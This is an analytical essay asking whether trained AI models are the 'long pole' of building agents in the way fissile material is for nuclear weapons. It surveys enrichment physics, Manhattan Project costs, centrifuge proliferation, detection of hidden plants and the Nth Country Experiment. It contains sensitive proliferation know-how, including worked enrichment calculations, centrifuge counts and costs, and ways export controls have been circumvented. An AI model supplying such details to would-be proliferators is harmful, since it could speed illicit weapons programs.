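# Fissile Material as the Hardest Part of Making a Nuclear Weapon, and Whether Trained AI Models Play the Same Role

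## What is a long pole, and what two things are being compared?

The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is producing fissile material, the material in which the nuclear explosion takes place. Designing the weapon is much easier. A parallel claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is that the hard part of making a capable AI agent is training a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, and that writing the software that turns the model into an agent is easy.

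Nonproliferation policy, the effort to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, is based largely on the nuclear claim. Inspectors and export controls focus on the plants that make fissile material and much less on bomb design, whose basic principles have been public for decades. If the AI claim is also true, whoever controls the models controls most of what matters about agents, and a rule that covered only the surrounding software would not delay anyone for long.

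*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Writers who borrow the idea of controlling a scarce input mostly treat advanced computer chips as the equivalent of fissile material, though some also propose guarding the trained models. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, and that it is digital and hard to detect. AI's many civilian uses have little bearing on which production step is hardest, but its being digital matters a good deal because a trained model is a file that people can copy.

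### Fissile material and weaponization

Some heavy atoms split when a neutron hits them. The split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms. A material that can keep this chain reaction going is fissile. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, the two most important are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The numbers mark isotopes, which are versions of an element that differ only in their number of neutrons. In policy discussions, "fissile material" usually means only material fit for a bomb, which in practice is highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium.

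A state can get fissile material for a weapon in two ways. One is to enrich natural uranium, which is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and it is difficult and expensive because the two isotopes are chemically alike and differ only slightly in weight. Fuel for ordinary power reactors is typically 2 to 5 percent uranium-235. Uranium is considered highly enriched at 20 percent or more, and levels above 80 percent are more useful for weapons.

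The other route uses a reactor. While the reactor runs, some of the uranium-238 in it absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. Operators then chemically separate the plutonium from the leftover uranium and the radioactive by-products, a step called reprocessing. None of this requires enriched uranium, so a state can take either route without the other.

The US Office of Technology Assessment, in *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), divided the making of a nuclear weapon into three stages and judged the first, producing fissile material, the most difficult. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) opens with the same judgment, and the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, still describes access to fissile material as the most significant barrier to proliferation. The Archive wrote this when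 it released records of the Nth Country Experiment, a 1960s exercise in which physicists new to the subject designed a credible bomb from open literature.

Here, weaponization means all the work of turning fissile material into a weapon: settling on a design, making the nuclear core, making the explosives and electronics that set it off, testing the parts and putting the whole together. The Carnegie Endowment's *Going Nuclear* (2001) uses the word only for the final assembly into something deliverable. According to the same guide, an early-generation design is within reach of most states, and the non-nuclear parts are less demanding than fissile material but still challenging. Iraq worked on those parts for several years and had not succeeded when the 1991 Gulf War began. So "easy" on the nuclear side means only easier than making the material.

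### The long pole

"Long pole" is project managers' slang. Raymond Chen (2008) explained it in *Microspeak* as the part of a project that is on the critical path because of its length. If a project has three independent sub-projects, the long pole is the one that finishes last. Chen thinks the image probably comes from a tent, where the longest pole determines how high the tent stands.

The critical path is the longest unbroken sequence of activities in a schedule, and it determines the earliest date the project can finish. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) illustrates it in *Best Practice 6* of its scheduling guide with the last days of building a house. Fitters need two days for the kitchen cabinets and one day for the laundry room cabinets, working on both at the same time. The plumbing fixtures can go in only when both rooms are ready. The laundry room job therefore has a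 day of slack, or "float", so finishing it a day late doesn't delay the house, and finishing it early doesn't speed the house up. Each day of delay in the kitchen delays the house by a day.

A weapons program has the same shape if its material and design work run side by side. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that a state can fund and carry out the non-nuclear development well before it has any suitable material, as Iraq did. The finishing time is then the longer of the two efforts, plus whatever has to wait for both:

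T = max(T_material, T_design) + T_assembly

T_design includes developing the non-nuclear parts, and T_assembly is the work that cannot start until the material exists and the design is ready. A hypothetical program might need eight years for material, three for design and one for assembly.

| Case | Material (years) | Design (years) | Assembly (years) | Finish (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 8 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
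| Design time halved | 8 | 1.5 | 1 | 9 |
| Material time halved | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Material time cut to a quarter | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Halving the design time doesn't produce the bomb any sooner, because the designers finish earlier and then wait longer for the material. Halving the material time brings the bomb forward by four years. Halving it again saves only one more year, because design is then the long pole. These results depend on the work running in parallel. If the same steps were done one after another, they would take twelve years, and halving the design time would save eighteen months.

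Estimates for Iran suggest that fissile material is not always the long pole. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Yes Virginia, Three to Five Years* (2010) records two US generals' testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee in April 2010. Ronald Burgess said that Iran could produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb within a year. James Cartwright estimated that a working weapon would take three to five years, even if Iran enriched uranium and developed the weapon simultaneously. On those figures, instant enrichment would have saved Iran a year at most, and possibly nothing.

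But the generals were counting from 2010, when Iran already had centrifuges running. Wood and colleagues date Iran's first centrifuge blueprints and components to 1987. Measured from then, the material took far longer than Cartwright's whole estimate, even after subtracting a suspension from 2003 to 2006. Which step is the long pole therefore depends partly on what a country already has, and a country with a civilian enrichment plant already has much of what it needs to make the material.

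### Three senses of "hardest"

In the nuclear claim, "hardest" can mean the step that costs the most, the step that sets the pace, or the step that outsiders can most easily detect or block. Fissile material fits all three meanings in the classic nuclear case, so writers rarely separate them, but they can describe different steps.

The evidence is fairly clear that the material costs more than the rest of the weapon. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that producing it in dedicated plants would cost many times as much as designing and making the other components, and the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb program, also spent most of its money on material. But a step's cost is a poor guide to whether it will hold up the project. A rich government can sometimes spend money to speed up an expensive step and then have to wait for a cheap one. The GAO guide warns managers that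 an important activity may not be on the critical path, while something as mundane as staff training may be.

Inspectors care about whether a step can be detected or blocked. A step that takes nearly all the budget and sets the schedule is still useless as a point of control if outsiders can do neither. Making fissile material requires large, specialized facilities, which the Office of Technology Assessment called the main chokepoints for controlling proliferation. It found that building and running them gives outsiders their best chance of discovering a secret program, while work on weapon components leaves far fewer signs.

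The gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates isotopes by weight, has made enrichment harder to detect. Wood and colleagues report that a centrifuge plant draws about 160 watts per square meter, roughly what a food-service building uses, against 10,000 for plants with the older gaseous-diffusion technology. A centrifuge plant can fit in an ordinary industrial building, and it leaks so little gas that detectors more than a few kilometers away will miss it. Wood and colleagues still call fissile material the most difficult step in making a nuclear weapon.

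### Models, scaffolds and agents

A current AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights. During training, developers show the model examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. If a developer puts the weights online for anyone to download and run, the model is called an open-weight model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of general-purpose AI and its risks, splits training into two main stages. In pre-training, the model gains broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples. Post-training then refines it for use, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. Agentic training applies reinforcement learning to tasks with many steps. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, describes a process in which the model takes an action such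 as a search, observes the result, and receives a reward based on how well it did on the task or its individual steps.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to plan a long weekend in Lisbon. The model writes an itinerary from what it learned in training. The person then looks up the flights, finds that the hotel is full, and makes the bookings.

The same model, with the same weights, can also run inside a program that can search the web, fill in forms and keep notes. The program sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model outputs text specifying a flight search, and the program runs the search and returns the results. The model then outputs the next step. If the results show that the hotel is full, the model tries another. This loop continues until the trip is booked or the model stops without booking it.

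The program surrounding the model is called the scaffold, or harness. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, defines it as everything in the agent that is fixed code and not model output: the standing instructions, the code that carries out the model's tool requests, the code that picks out the final answer, and supporting infrastructure. An agent is a model and a scaffold that together pursue a goal over many steps. Running a trained model is called inference, and the computing power it requires is called inference compute. The Lisbon agent uses much more inference compute than the chatbot because it may call the model fifty times, while the chatbot called it once.

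Systems with identical weights can behave differently. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) point out that a model answering a question gets a short, tidy description, while an agent has to work out what matters from a stream of emails, chats and files. The scaffold also turns the model's text into actions. They therefore argue that a model's statements about what it would do are weak evidence of what an agent built on it will do, though they concede their case is preliminary.

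### What must be true for the comparison to hold

The trained model corresponds to fissile material, and the scaffold to weaponization. The comparison holds only if models are scarce and costly, scaffolds are easy to build, and a model plus an easy scaffold is enough to make a capable agent.

Cost is the best supported of these. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that pre-training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Scarcity is less well supported, because a single published or stolen file of weights can serve everyone who obtains it, whereas one country's plutonium does nothing for its neighbor. For a person who downloads an open-weight model, T_material is close to zero, so the scaffold becomes the long pole even if it is easy to build. Developers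 can also pass on some of a model's capability cheaply through distillation, which means training another model on the stronger model's outputs.

The scaffold parts that *SIA* lists look like ordinary software, which is some reason to expect that competent programmers can build a scaffold. But a list of parts doesn't show how hard it is to make them work together reliably, as Iraq's engineers found with theirs.

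It is an open question whether a model and an easy scaffold are enough. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new language model, compares a version of that model with a competitor, Qwen3A-35B-Base, after the same introductory agentic training. The version had been trained to reason but had seen no tool-use data, and it did substantially worse on most agentic benchmarks. When its developers added tool-use data to the pre-training, most of the gap closed. The initial gap proves little by itself because the two models differ in other ways too, but the improvement after the change of data is stronger evidence that tool-use data matters.

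If that result is typical, a simple scaffold cannot supply all of an agent's ability, because some of it comes from training the model to act. Training would still be the hard step. But a model trained only to reason would resemble low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb as it is but greatly reduces the work of making material that can.

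## Why does making fissile material take most of the effort, and is that still so?

By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had spent about $1.9 billion, most of it on factories. The breakdown below comes from a Brookings Institution study of the cost of American nuclear weapons, which used figures from the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated the percentages in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013).

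| Site or heading | Spending to 31 December 1945 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, total | 1,188 | 63% |
| – K-25 gaseous-diffusion plant | 512 | 27% |
| – Y-12 electromagnetic plant | 478 | 25% |
| – Headquarters and central utilities | 156 | 8% |
| – Clinton Laboratories | 27 | 1% |
| – S-50 thermal-diffusion plant | 16 | 1% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
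| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium, and Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium. Together they cost about 21 times as much as Los Alamos, in New Mexico, which designed the bombs.

Nearly three quarters of the total went on building and equipping plants, and the rest on running them. This money paid for the capacity to keep making bombs, so the often-quoted average of $5 billion per bomb (in 1996 dollars) is a poor estimate of what the next one would have cost.

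The shares exaggerate what a country has to spend on material, because the project paid for several routes at once. Oak Ridge had three kinds of enrichment plant, and the heavy water was a backup in case the graphite in Hanford's reactors did not work. A government that knew which method would work could have built only that one. But Hanford alone cost more than five times as much as Los Alamos, so material would have been the bigger expense even if the project had enriched no uranium.

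The table is weaker evidence about how long each step took. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, paid for rival plants partly to save time, so that spending reflects haste as much as difficulty. Wellerstein describes a case from the summer of 1945 when design would have been the slow step. After the first test explosion, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested reworking the uranium meant for the Hiroshima bomb into several bombs of the other design. Groves refused because the redesign would take time and he wanted the weapon ready soon.

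Germany's wartime program is better evidence that producing fissile material also determined how fast a weapons program could progress. Wellerstein thinks German scientists were not too far behind in their understanding, though they had some things wrong. But they lacked an industrial program to produce the material, and he thinks this mattered far more than whether Werner Heisenberg, their leading physicist, fully understood chain reactions.

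### Why separating isotopes is laborious

Enrichment relies on gas molecules containing uranium-235 being less than 1 percent lighter than those containing uranium-238. K-25 used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps push the gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly faster.

According to Wood and colleagues, a single pass of gaseous diffusion can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.4 percent. Natural uranium has about one atom of uranium-235 to 140 of uranium-238, and weapons-grade uranium has about nine to one, so the ratio has to rise some 1,250-fold. That takes nearly 1,800 passes, even if each one achieves the full 0.4 percent.

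According to Oelrich and Barzashka in *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, real plants used thousands of steps and had to recompress the gas after each one. That is why the plants were so large and used so much electricity. Oelrich and Barzashka think the need for electricity also explains why the first plant was in the Tennessee Valley, which had hydroelectric dams.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU. The measure rests on a "value function" that the physicist Paul Dirac derived:

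V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here x is the fraction of uranium-235. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture approaches purity in either direction. Separative work is the value of everything that comes out of the plant minus the value of what went in:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and the subscripts mark the fraction of uranium-235 in each. The waste, which engineers call tails, still contains some uranium-235 because removing the rest would take too much work.

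Suppose a state wants 25 kg of uranium at 90 percent, roughly enough for one early-generation weapon. It starts from natural uranium at 0.711 percent and discards tails at 0.3 percent. Since no uranium-235 disappears along the way, the amount of feed follows from the percentages:

F = 25 × (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 5,456 kg

So the plant takes in about 5.5 tonnes and throws away all but 25 kg. The value function gives 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, and the work comes to:

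SWU = 25 × 1.758 + 5,431 × 5.771 − 5,456 × 4.869 ≈ 4,800

The product accounts for only 44 of the roughly 31,400 units of value that leave the plant. Almost all the rest is in the tails, because the job is mostly removing uranium-238 from a very large amount of material. The plant's operators can also use less uranium by doing more separation work. If they reduce the tails to 0.2 percent uranium-235, the same 25 kg needs only 4.4 tonnes of feed but about 5,700 SWU.

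Most of the work comes early. The next table follows the same 25 kg through two intermediate levels, with tails at 0.3 percent throughout.

| Enrichment reached | Uranium still in process (kg) | Work done so far (SWU) | Share of total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 5,456 | 0 | 0% |
| 4% (reactor fuel) | 606 | 3,200 | 66% |
| 20% | 114 | 4,360 | 90% |
| 90% | 25 | 4,820 | 100% |

About two thirds of the work of enriching uranium to 90 percent is over by the time it reaches 4 percent. By then the plant has removed about 116 of the 140 unwanted atoms that came with each atom of uranium-235. It has also reduced the material from five and a half tonnes to about 600 kg, so every later step has far less to process.

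Oelrich and Barzashka similarly find that a bomb program saves more than 65 percent of the enrichment time if it starts with stockpiled reactor fuel. They estimate that a plant sized to fuel one nuclear power station could produce enough highly enriched uranium for about twenty bombs a year, while Wood and colleagues put the number in the dozens.

The 4,800 units are the same whichever machine does the work. Technology changes what each unit costs in money, electricity and buildings.

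### The plutonium route

Plutonium and uranium are different elements, so a reprocessing plant can separate them chemically, without sorting atoms by weight. Building the reactor and the reprocessing plant is not trivial, but Oelrich and Barzashka judge that in practice plutonium has been easier to produce than highly enriched uranium. However, a plutonium bomb is much harder to design and make than the simplest uranium bomb. Each route therefore had one hard step, either enriching the uranium or designing the plutonium bomb.

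The first four nuclear states used plutonium in nearly all their weapons. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one of Wood's co-authors, tells this history in a chapter of Henry Sokolski's collection *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014). Governments trying to stop the spread of weapons later made the plutonium route harder. They promoted power reactors that need refueling only every year or two, since frequent refueling produces better weapons material and would arouse suspicion. The United States gave up reprocessing its own fuel in the 1970s, partly to persuade other countries that they did not need to reprocess theirs either.

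But the reactors that are poor at making weapons plutonium run on enriched uranium, which in the 1950s and 1960s only the big nuclear powers could supply. Customers who disliked depending on the United States or the Soviet Union had a reason to enrich their own. That reason grew stronger in 1973, when the United States briefly stopped taking orders because it feared that demand would exceed its capacity. By then there was a much cheaper way to enrich uranium.

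### The gas centrifuge

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect towards the wall. Wood and colleagues report that the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in a centrifuge's enriched stream is typically 1.2 to 1.5 times the ratio in its waste stream. For gaseous diffusion, the enriched stream's ratio is at most 1.004 times the waste stream's. A few dozen passes through centrifuges can therefore enrich uranium as much as thousands of passes by diffusion.

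The Manhattan Project abandoned the centrifuge in 1944. In 1941 it had been the favorite, with nearly four times the funding of gaseous diffusion, according to *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012). All the work went to one laboratory at the University of Virginia, whose machines never became reliable enough. Captured German and Austrian scientists in the Soviet Union solved the problem by the early 1950s, and one of them, Gernot Zippe, repeated the work in Virginia between 1958 and 1960.

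Kemp argues that most of the engineering ideas behind the fix dated from around 1900, so a working centrifuge was possible during the war, but the Americans didn't find it. Wellerstein calls this a bold conclusion. Wood and colleagues, Kemp among them, had earlier given a more cautious explanation, that the necessary mechanical parts were not yet good enough. If Kemp is right, part of the half-billion dollars spent on K-25 was needed because the centrifuge design was unfinished, and even the classic case makes enrichment look harder than it had to be.

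The US government published Zippe's reports and then, in 1960, tried to make the subject secret. Within a decade nine countries had successful programs. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) uses this history to make a general argument against relying on technology controls. Kemp studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or restricted materials. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said that technology had once been a barrier, but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

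The chapter in Sokolski's collection reports that, of the twenty countries that acquired centrifuges, seventeen began with small, simple machines and fourteen succeeded without foreign assistance. (Accounts of the study differ slightly. The interview gives 21 programs, and one review gives thirteen unaided countries.) Teams of 10 to 20 engineers built prototypes in one to two years. In the programs with known dates, getting a basic machine ready for mass production took 25 months on average, give or take 11.

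The early American and British programs each had no more than fifteen technical staff, who had no experience with centrifuges and only basic metalworking equipment. They needed about fifteen months. Australia's program, the slowest independent one on record, took almost six years to get a set of linked machines working, but it never had more than six people.

Kemp thinks mass-producing centrifuges is a larger job than developing them, but an easier one. The British hired unskilled workers for the assembly line of their first pilot plant. He estimates that the centrifuges for a plant making one bomb's worth of uranium a year would cost less than $10 million in 2012 dollars.

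*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) reproduces a passage from the article that puts the cost of the whole plant at as little as $20 million. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run off one diesel generator. K-25, the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under a single roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By Wellerstein's conversion, it cost about $8 billion in 2012 dollars, or 400 times the $20 million figure. The comparison is uneven because K-25's builders wanted far more than one bomb a year, but the gap would still be large after a substantial correction for that.

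Kemp's twenty countries all acquired centrifuges, so their record is a better guide to how long success takes than to how often attempts succeed. Many, such as Japan, Sweden and West Germany, were also industrial countries with plenty of engineers. To reach his broadest claim, about "nearly any state", Kemp has to infer that tools and published information have improved enough to make up for having less industry and fewer engineers. He may well be right, since computers and machine tools have improved enormously since the 1960s.

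Older government studies partly support him. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) includes a secret 1960 report by analysts at Union Carbide, a commission contractor. They thought a small hidden centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult" to build. They estimated that an industrial country such as Sweden would need about five years to produce weapons-grade uranium, one with limited industry such as Brazil about six and a half, and, with outside help, a non-industrial one such as Egypt about eight.

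In 1964 the contractor raised its estimates to eight years for the first group and nine for the second, or five and seven years for countries in those groups that knew something of American progress. It thought the third group could not develop centrifuges without help.

These numbers are much higher than Kemp's 25 months, but they cover more of the work. Kemp's average ends when a state has a centrifuge ready for mass production, whereas Union Carbide's analysts counted the time until it had enriched uranium. Between those two points, a state has to build thousands of centrifuges and make them work together. In 1960, nobody was known to have done that with even two.

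### What still stands in the way

Oelrich and Barzashka, writing before Kemp, were less pessimistic about export controls. They said that building centrifuges had become easier but was "still not yet easy", and that it required materials, parts and precision tools unusual enough for governments to monitor. Kemp argues that this is true mainly of advanced centrifuges. In his view, a simple one needs few controlled items, and a country can make most of what it cannot buy. MIT News reported that he found evidence in public sources that North Korea may have got round the controls by making centrifuge equipment itself.

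The two positions are closer than they look. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) notes that Kemp did not want to abolish controls, which he thought useful against better centrifuges and other routes to fissile material. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, agreed with Kemp that controls can hinder a state but never stop it. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins explains that controls force a state to develop its own machines and spend time dealing with the faults that follow. In the terms of the last section, controls add to T_material but cannot make it infinite.

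Kemp also says that running a research and development program at all remains hard. He says politics and bureaucracy held back Libya, and possibly Iraq, more than technology did, and that export controls can make these weaknesses worse.

In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery centers his argument on organization and tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and from one another and cannot fully write down. His main case is A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who copied centrifuge designs from the European enrichment company Urenco for Pakistan and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

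Montgomery thinks Khan's network slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, though most accounts treat it as a disaster for nonproliferation. Khan had stolen incomplete plans for a difficult centrifuge that Urenco itself had abandoned, and he brought nobody who understood the design. Pakistan took six years to complete its version, while simpler homegrown centrifuges took about two years on average. Khan's customers had the same problems. They also bought similar parts, so intelligence agencies knew what to look for, and the network's exposure revealed its customers' programs too.

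This is good evidence that a blueprint is a poor substitute for people who know how to build what it describes. It is weaker evidence against Kemp, who tells much the same story about Khan but draws the opposite lesson, that Pakistan would probably have gone faster on its own. Montgomery's hardest cases are countries that sought technology abroad because they lacked confidence in their own engineers, so his account has little bearing on the fourteen that succeeded without help.

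If so many countries could make the material, why do so few have the bomb? Montgomery thinks part of the answer is a lack of motive, which he believes kept Japan, Sweden and several others from going far toward a bomb. Jenkins credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nearly all states have renounced nuclear weapons. He believes its members see a shared benefit in keeping the treaty and don't want arms races with their neighbors.

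Kemp would agree, since he concludes that governments should work on the reasons states want weapons. But this also means we can't determine how difficult enrichment is from the small number of nuclear powers, because we don't know whether the countries that never tried would have succeeded.

### Hiding a plant and finding one

Cheap enrichment matters more because outsiders have a poor record of detecting it. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States did not learn that such plants existed until after the Soviet collapse, some 34 years later. American analysts misjudged China's program for almost two decades, and Libya's went unnoticed for about 16 years. Kemp gives these cases in the Sokolski chapter and argues that black-market purchases did more than anything else to expose programs. A state that buys nothing from known smugglers has a better chance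 of staying hidden.

There is some reason to think detection can improve. Kemp has described how inspectors who detected a trace of uranium gas in the air might use weather records to work out where it came from. MIT News quotes him as saying that if they could narrow the source to a few buildings, they could ask for access under existing legal powers. Montgomery says heat probably helped reveal a secret North Korean plant at Kangson, although Wood and colleagues had judged a typical centrifuge plant too cool for infrared cameras to detect.

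In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) describe a race between new technologies that help a state hide a weapons program and those that help others find it. The first group includes 3D printing, which might make parts outside the reach of export controls, and AI models that could do the work of scarce experts. The second includes better satellites and software that searches images and trade records for anything unusual. They think the detection tools are probably ahead today, but they worry that commercial demand continuously improves the first group, while governments tend to upgrade detection in bursts, after a scandal.

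They turn this into a simple model. An index P stands for the ability to hide and D for the ability to detect, and the balance between them is:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

RAI stands for "Relative Advantage Index". P starts at 20 and D at 50, so detection begins 30 points ahead. P then grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. In the standard case, D rises by 5 points in year three and 4 points in year seven. Allison and Herzog assume that there is one secret attempt at a bomb every twenty years, and that the chance of detecting it falls as P catches up with D, though never below 10 percent. They also test an expensive "moonshot" program that improves detection sooner and by much more than in the standard case, and a version in which more states are tempted to cheat once hiding becomes easy. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected program within ten years.

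| AI progress (initial doubling time of P) | Standard detection | Moonshot detection | Standard, more states tempted | Moonshot, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (36 months) | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive (25 months) | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative (7 months) | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection nearly removes the risk if methods of hiding improve slowly, but it barely helps if they improve fast. Allison and Herzog conclude that in the fast case, governments would gain more from controlling the enabling technology and reducing states' reasons to want a bomb than from better detection.

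The percentages are less precise than they look. One attempt every twenty years, with a 90 percent chance of escaping notice, gives an expected 0.045 undetected attempts per year while hiding is ahead of detection. In the slowest case, hiding overtakes detection after 6.3 years, leaving 3.7 years of the decade, and 3.7 × 0.045 is 0.17, the model's figure for expected undetected programs. The same calculation matches the model's figures in the other two rows of the standard case. The result therefore depends almost entirely on when the curves cross, which follows from starting values and growth rates that Allison and Herzog chose. They call the index a heuristic and say it is not a prediction.

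The growth rates are the most doubtful part. The 7-month figure comes from the pace at which some AI capabilities were doubling in 2025, but an AI model that gets twice as good at engineering doesn't make a plant twice as hard to find. The plant still needs uranium, electricity and thousands of machines. Montgomery makes this point about 3D printing. He notes that a building full of printed centrifuges gives off as much heat as one full of ordinary centrifuges, and that orders for the special metal powders would be a new warning sign. He expects the net effect of 3D printing, AI and remote sensing to be small, because each advance tends to provoke a response from the other side.

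Allison and Herzog reply that AI differs from the technologies in Montgomery's history because states already have plenty of people who can use it, and because it may pass on some of the practical know-how that Khan's customers lacked. That is a fair objection to reasoning from the Khan case, but it bears much more on how fast a state could learn to build a plant than on how well the state could hide it once finished.

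### How far the long pole has shortened

Kemp's figures put T_material at roughly four years for a state that starts from nothing today. Development takes about two years. Kemp thinks a small workforce could build the roughly 5,000 basic centrifuges in another year, and the centrifuges would then need about a year to enrich 25 kg. This assumes nothing goes wrong, which is optimistic given that Pakistan spent six years on its centrifuge design alone. General Cartwright estimated in 2010 that Iran would need a similar time, three to five years, for a complete weapon. For a competent state, producing the material may still take longer than weaponization, but the difference is now small.

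A state that already has a civilian enrichment industry has a stock of reactor fuel, and making that fuel took two thirds of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade uranium. Wood and colleagues estimate that a centrifuge plant built to make such fuel could begin turning it into weapons-grade uranium within days. If the plant is large enough, it would produce enough material for a first bomb long before a new design team was ready to use it, so the date of the first bomb would depend on how long weaponization took.

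Even the ranking by cost is less certain than it was. Los Alamos cost about $1.2 billion in 2012 dollars, around sixty times Kemp's figure for a small centrifuge plant. Weapon design has become cheaper too, so this doesn't prove that the order has reversed. But the 1945 shares reflect what fissile material cost with the machines of 1945. Which part of a project takes the most effort depends on the technology of the time, and within about two decades the centrifuge, which at first needed only a handful of engineers, reduced the effort of making fissile material.

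## What did the Nth Country Experiment test and find?

In the Nth Country Experiment, which ran from 1964 to 1967, three young physicists at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, designed a plutonium bomb from published literature. People who argue that design is the easy part of a weapons program usually cite this experiment. Much of the record is still secret, and the experiment tested less than many accounts suggest.

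### The Nth country problem

In the late 1950s, American intelligence analysts worried about a "fourth country" building a bomb after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. After France tested its first bomb in early 1960, according to the National Security Archive, analysts began to speak of an "Nth country" because nobody knew how many more there would be. In *The Role of Smaller Powers*, Doty (1960) listed twenty countries that could develop nuclear weapons on their own, among them Denmark, Hungary and Yugoslavia, and expected at least six more nuclear powers within a decade. In March 1963, President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

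American intelligence agencies were calmer, judging in the National Intelligence Estimate *Nuclear Weapons and Delivery Capabilities of Free World Countries* (1961) that a country would need between a few years and a decade to produce its first crude weapons. They thought that in most cases, most of that time would go to building and running the plants that make the fissile material. So the lesson people now draw from the experiment was already the official American view three years before it began.

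The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) lists eight countries besides France with the means to build usable weapons within ten years. The agencies believed that only China had started. The table gives their estimates of the time between a decision to build a bomb and the first test.

| Country | 1961 estimate | 1963 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1–2 years | 1–2 years |
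| Sweden | 3–4 years | 2–3 years |
| Israel | test in 1966–67 | 2–3 years |
| West Germany | 4–5 years | 4–5 years |
| India | 5–6 years | 4–5 years |
| Italy | 5–6 years | 5–6 years |
| Japan | 5–6 years | 5–6 years |
| China | not covered | test in 1964 at the earliest |

These figures are based on the assumption that each country's scientists could work out a design. James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer who helped run the experiment, later said that nobody had looked very thoroughly into the minimum conditions for making a bomb.

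### The question and the rules

The fullest account is the *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), which Frank edited and the designers partly wrote. Frank described two technical problems facing a country that wants a small stockpile: making the material and designing the weapon. Livermore studied only the design problem, to find out whether a few capable physicists unfamiliar with nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified sources.

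The bomb was to have a "militarily significant yield". The designers were given no definition of this, only the suggestion that a small number of such weapons should noticeably affect a small nation's foreign relations.

They could read anything unclassified, as long as they recorded where each piece of information came from. If they needed a calculation, an experiment or a literature search, they had to submit a specific written request to a committee of laboratory staff. The committee answered only what they asked. Frank compared it to a New Englander who, when a tourist asks whether the road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

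The designers and the committee communicated only in writing because the committee feared that its members' facial expressions might reveal secrets. American law also treated any bomb design as secret as soon as someone wrote it down, even if it drew only on public sources. The designers therefore held security clearances to cover the work they produced, although the rules barred them from seeing existing classified work.

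Under the last rule, they had to assume that any material could be made into any shape, so the experiment did not include buying or fabricating parts.

### The three physicists

David Dobson and David Pipkorn started in May 1964, officially half time. Both had just finished doctorates, Dobson at Berkeley on radioactive decay and Pipkorn at Illinois on solid-state physics. Robert Selden, who had studied liquid helium at Wisconsin and came to Livermore on an Army assignment, joined full time in March 1965. At his interview he tried to mention everything he knew about nuclear physics, and he found it strange that the interviewer didn't mind how little he knew.

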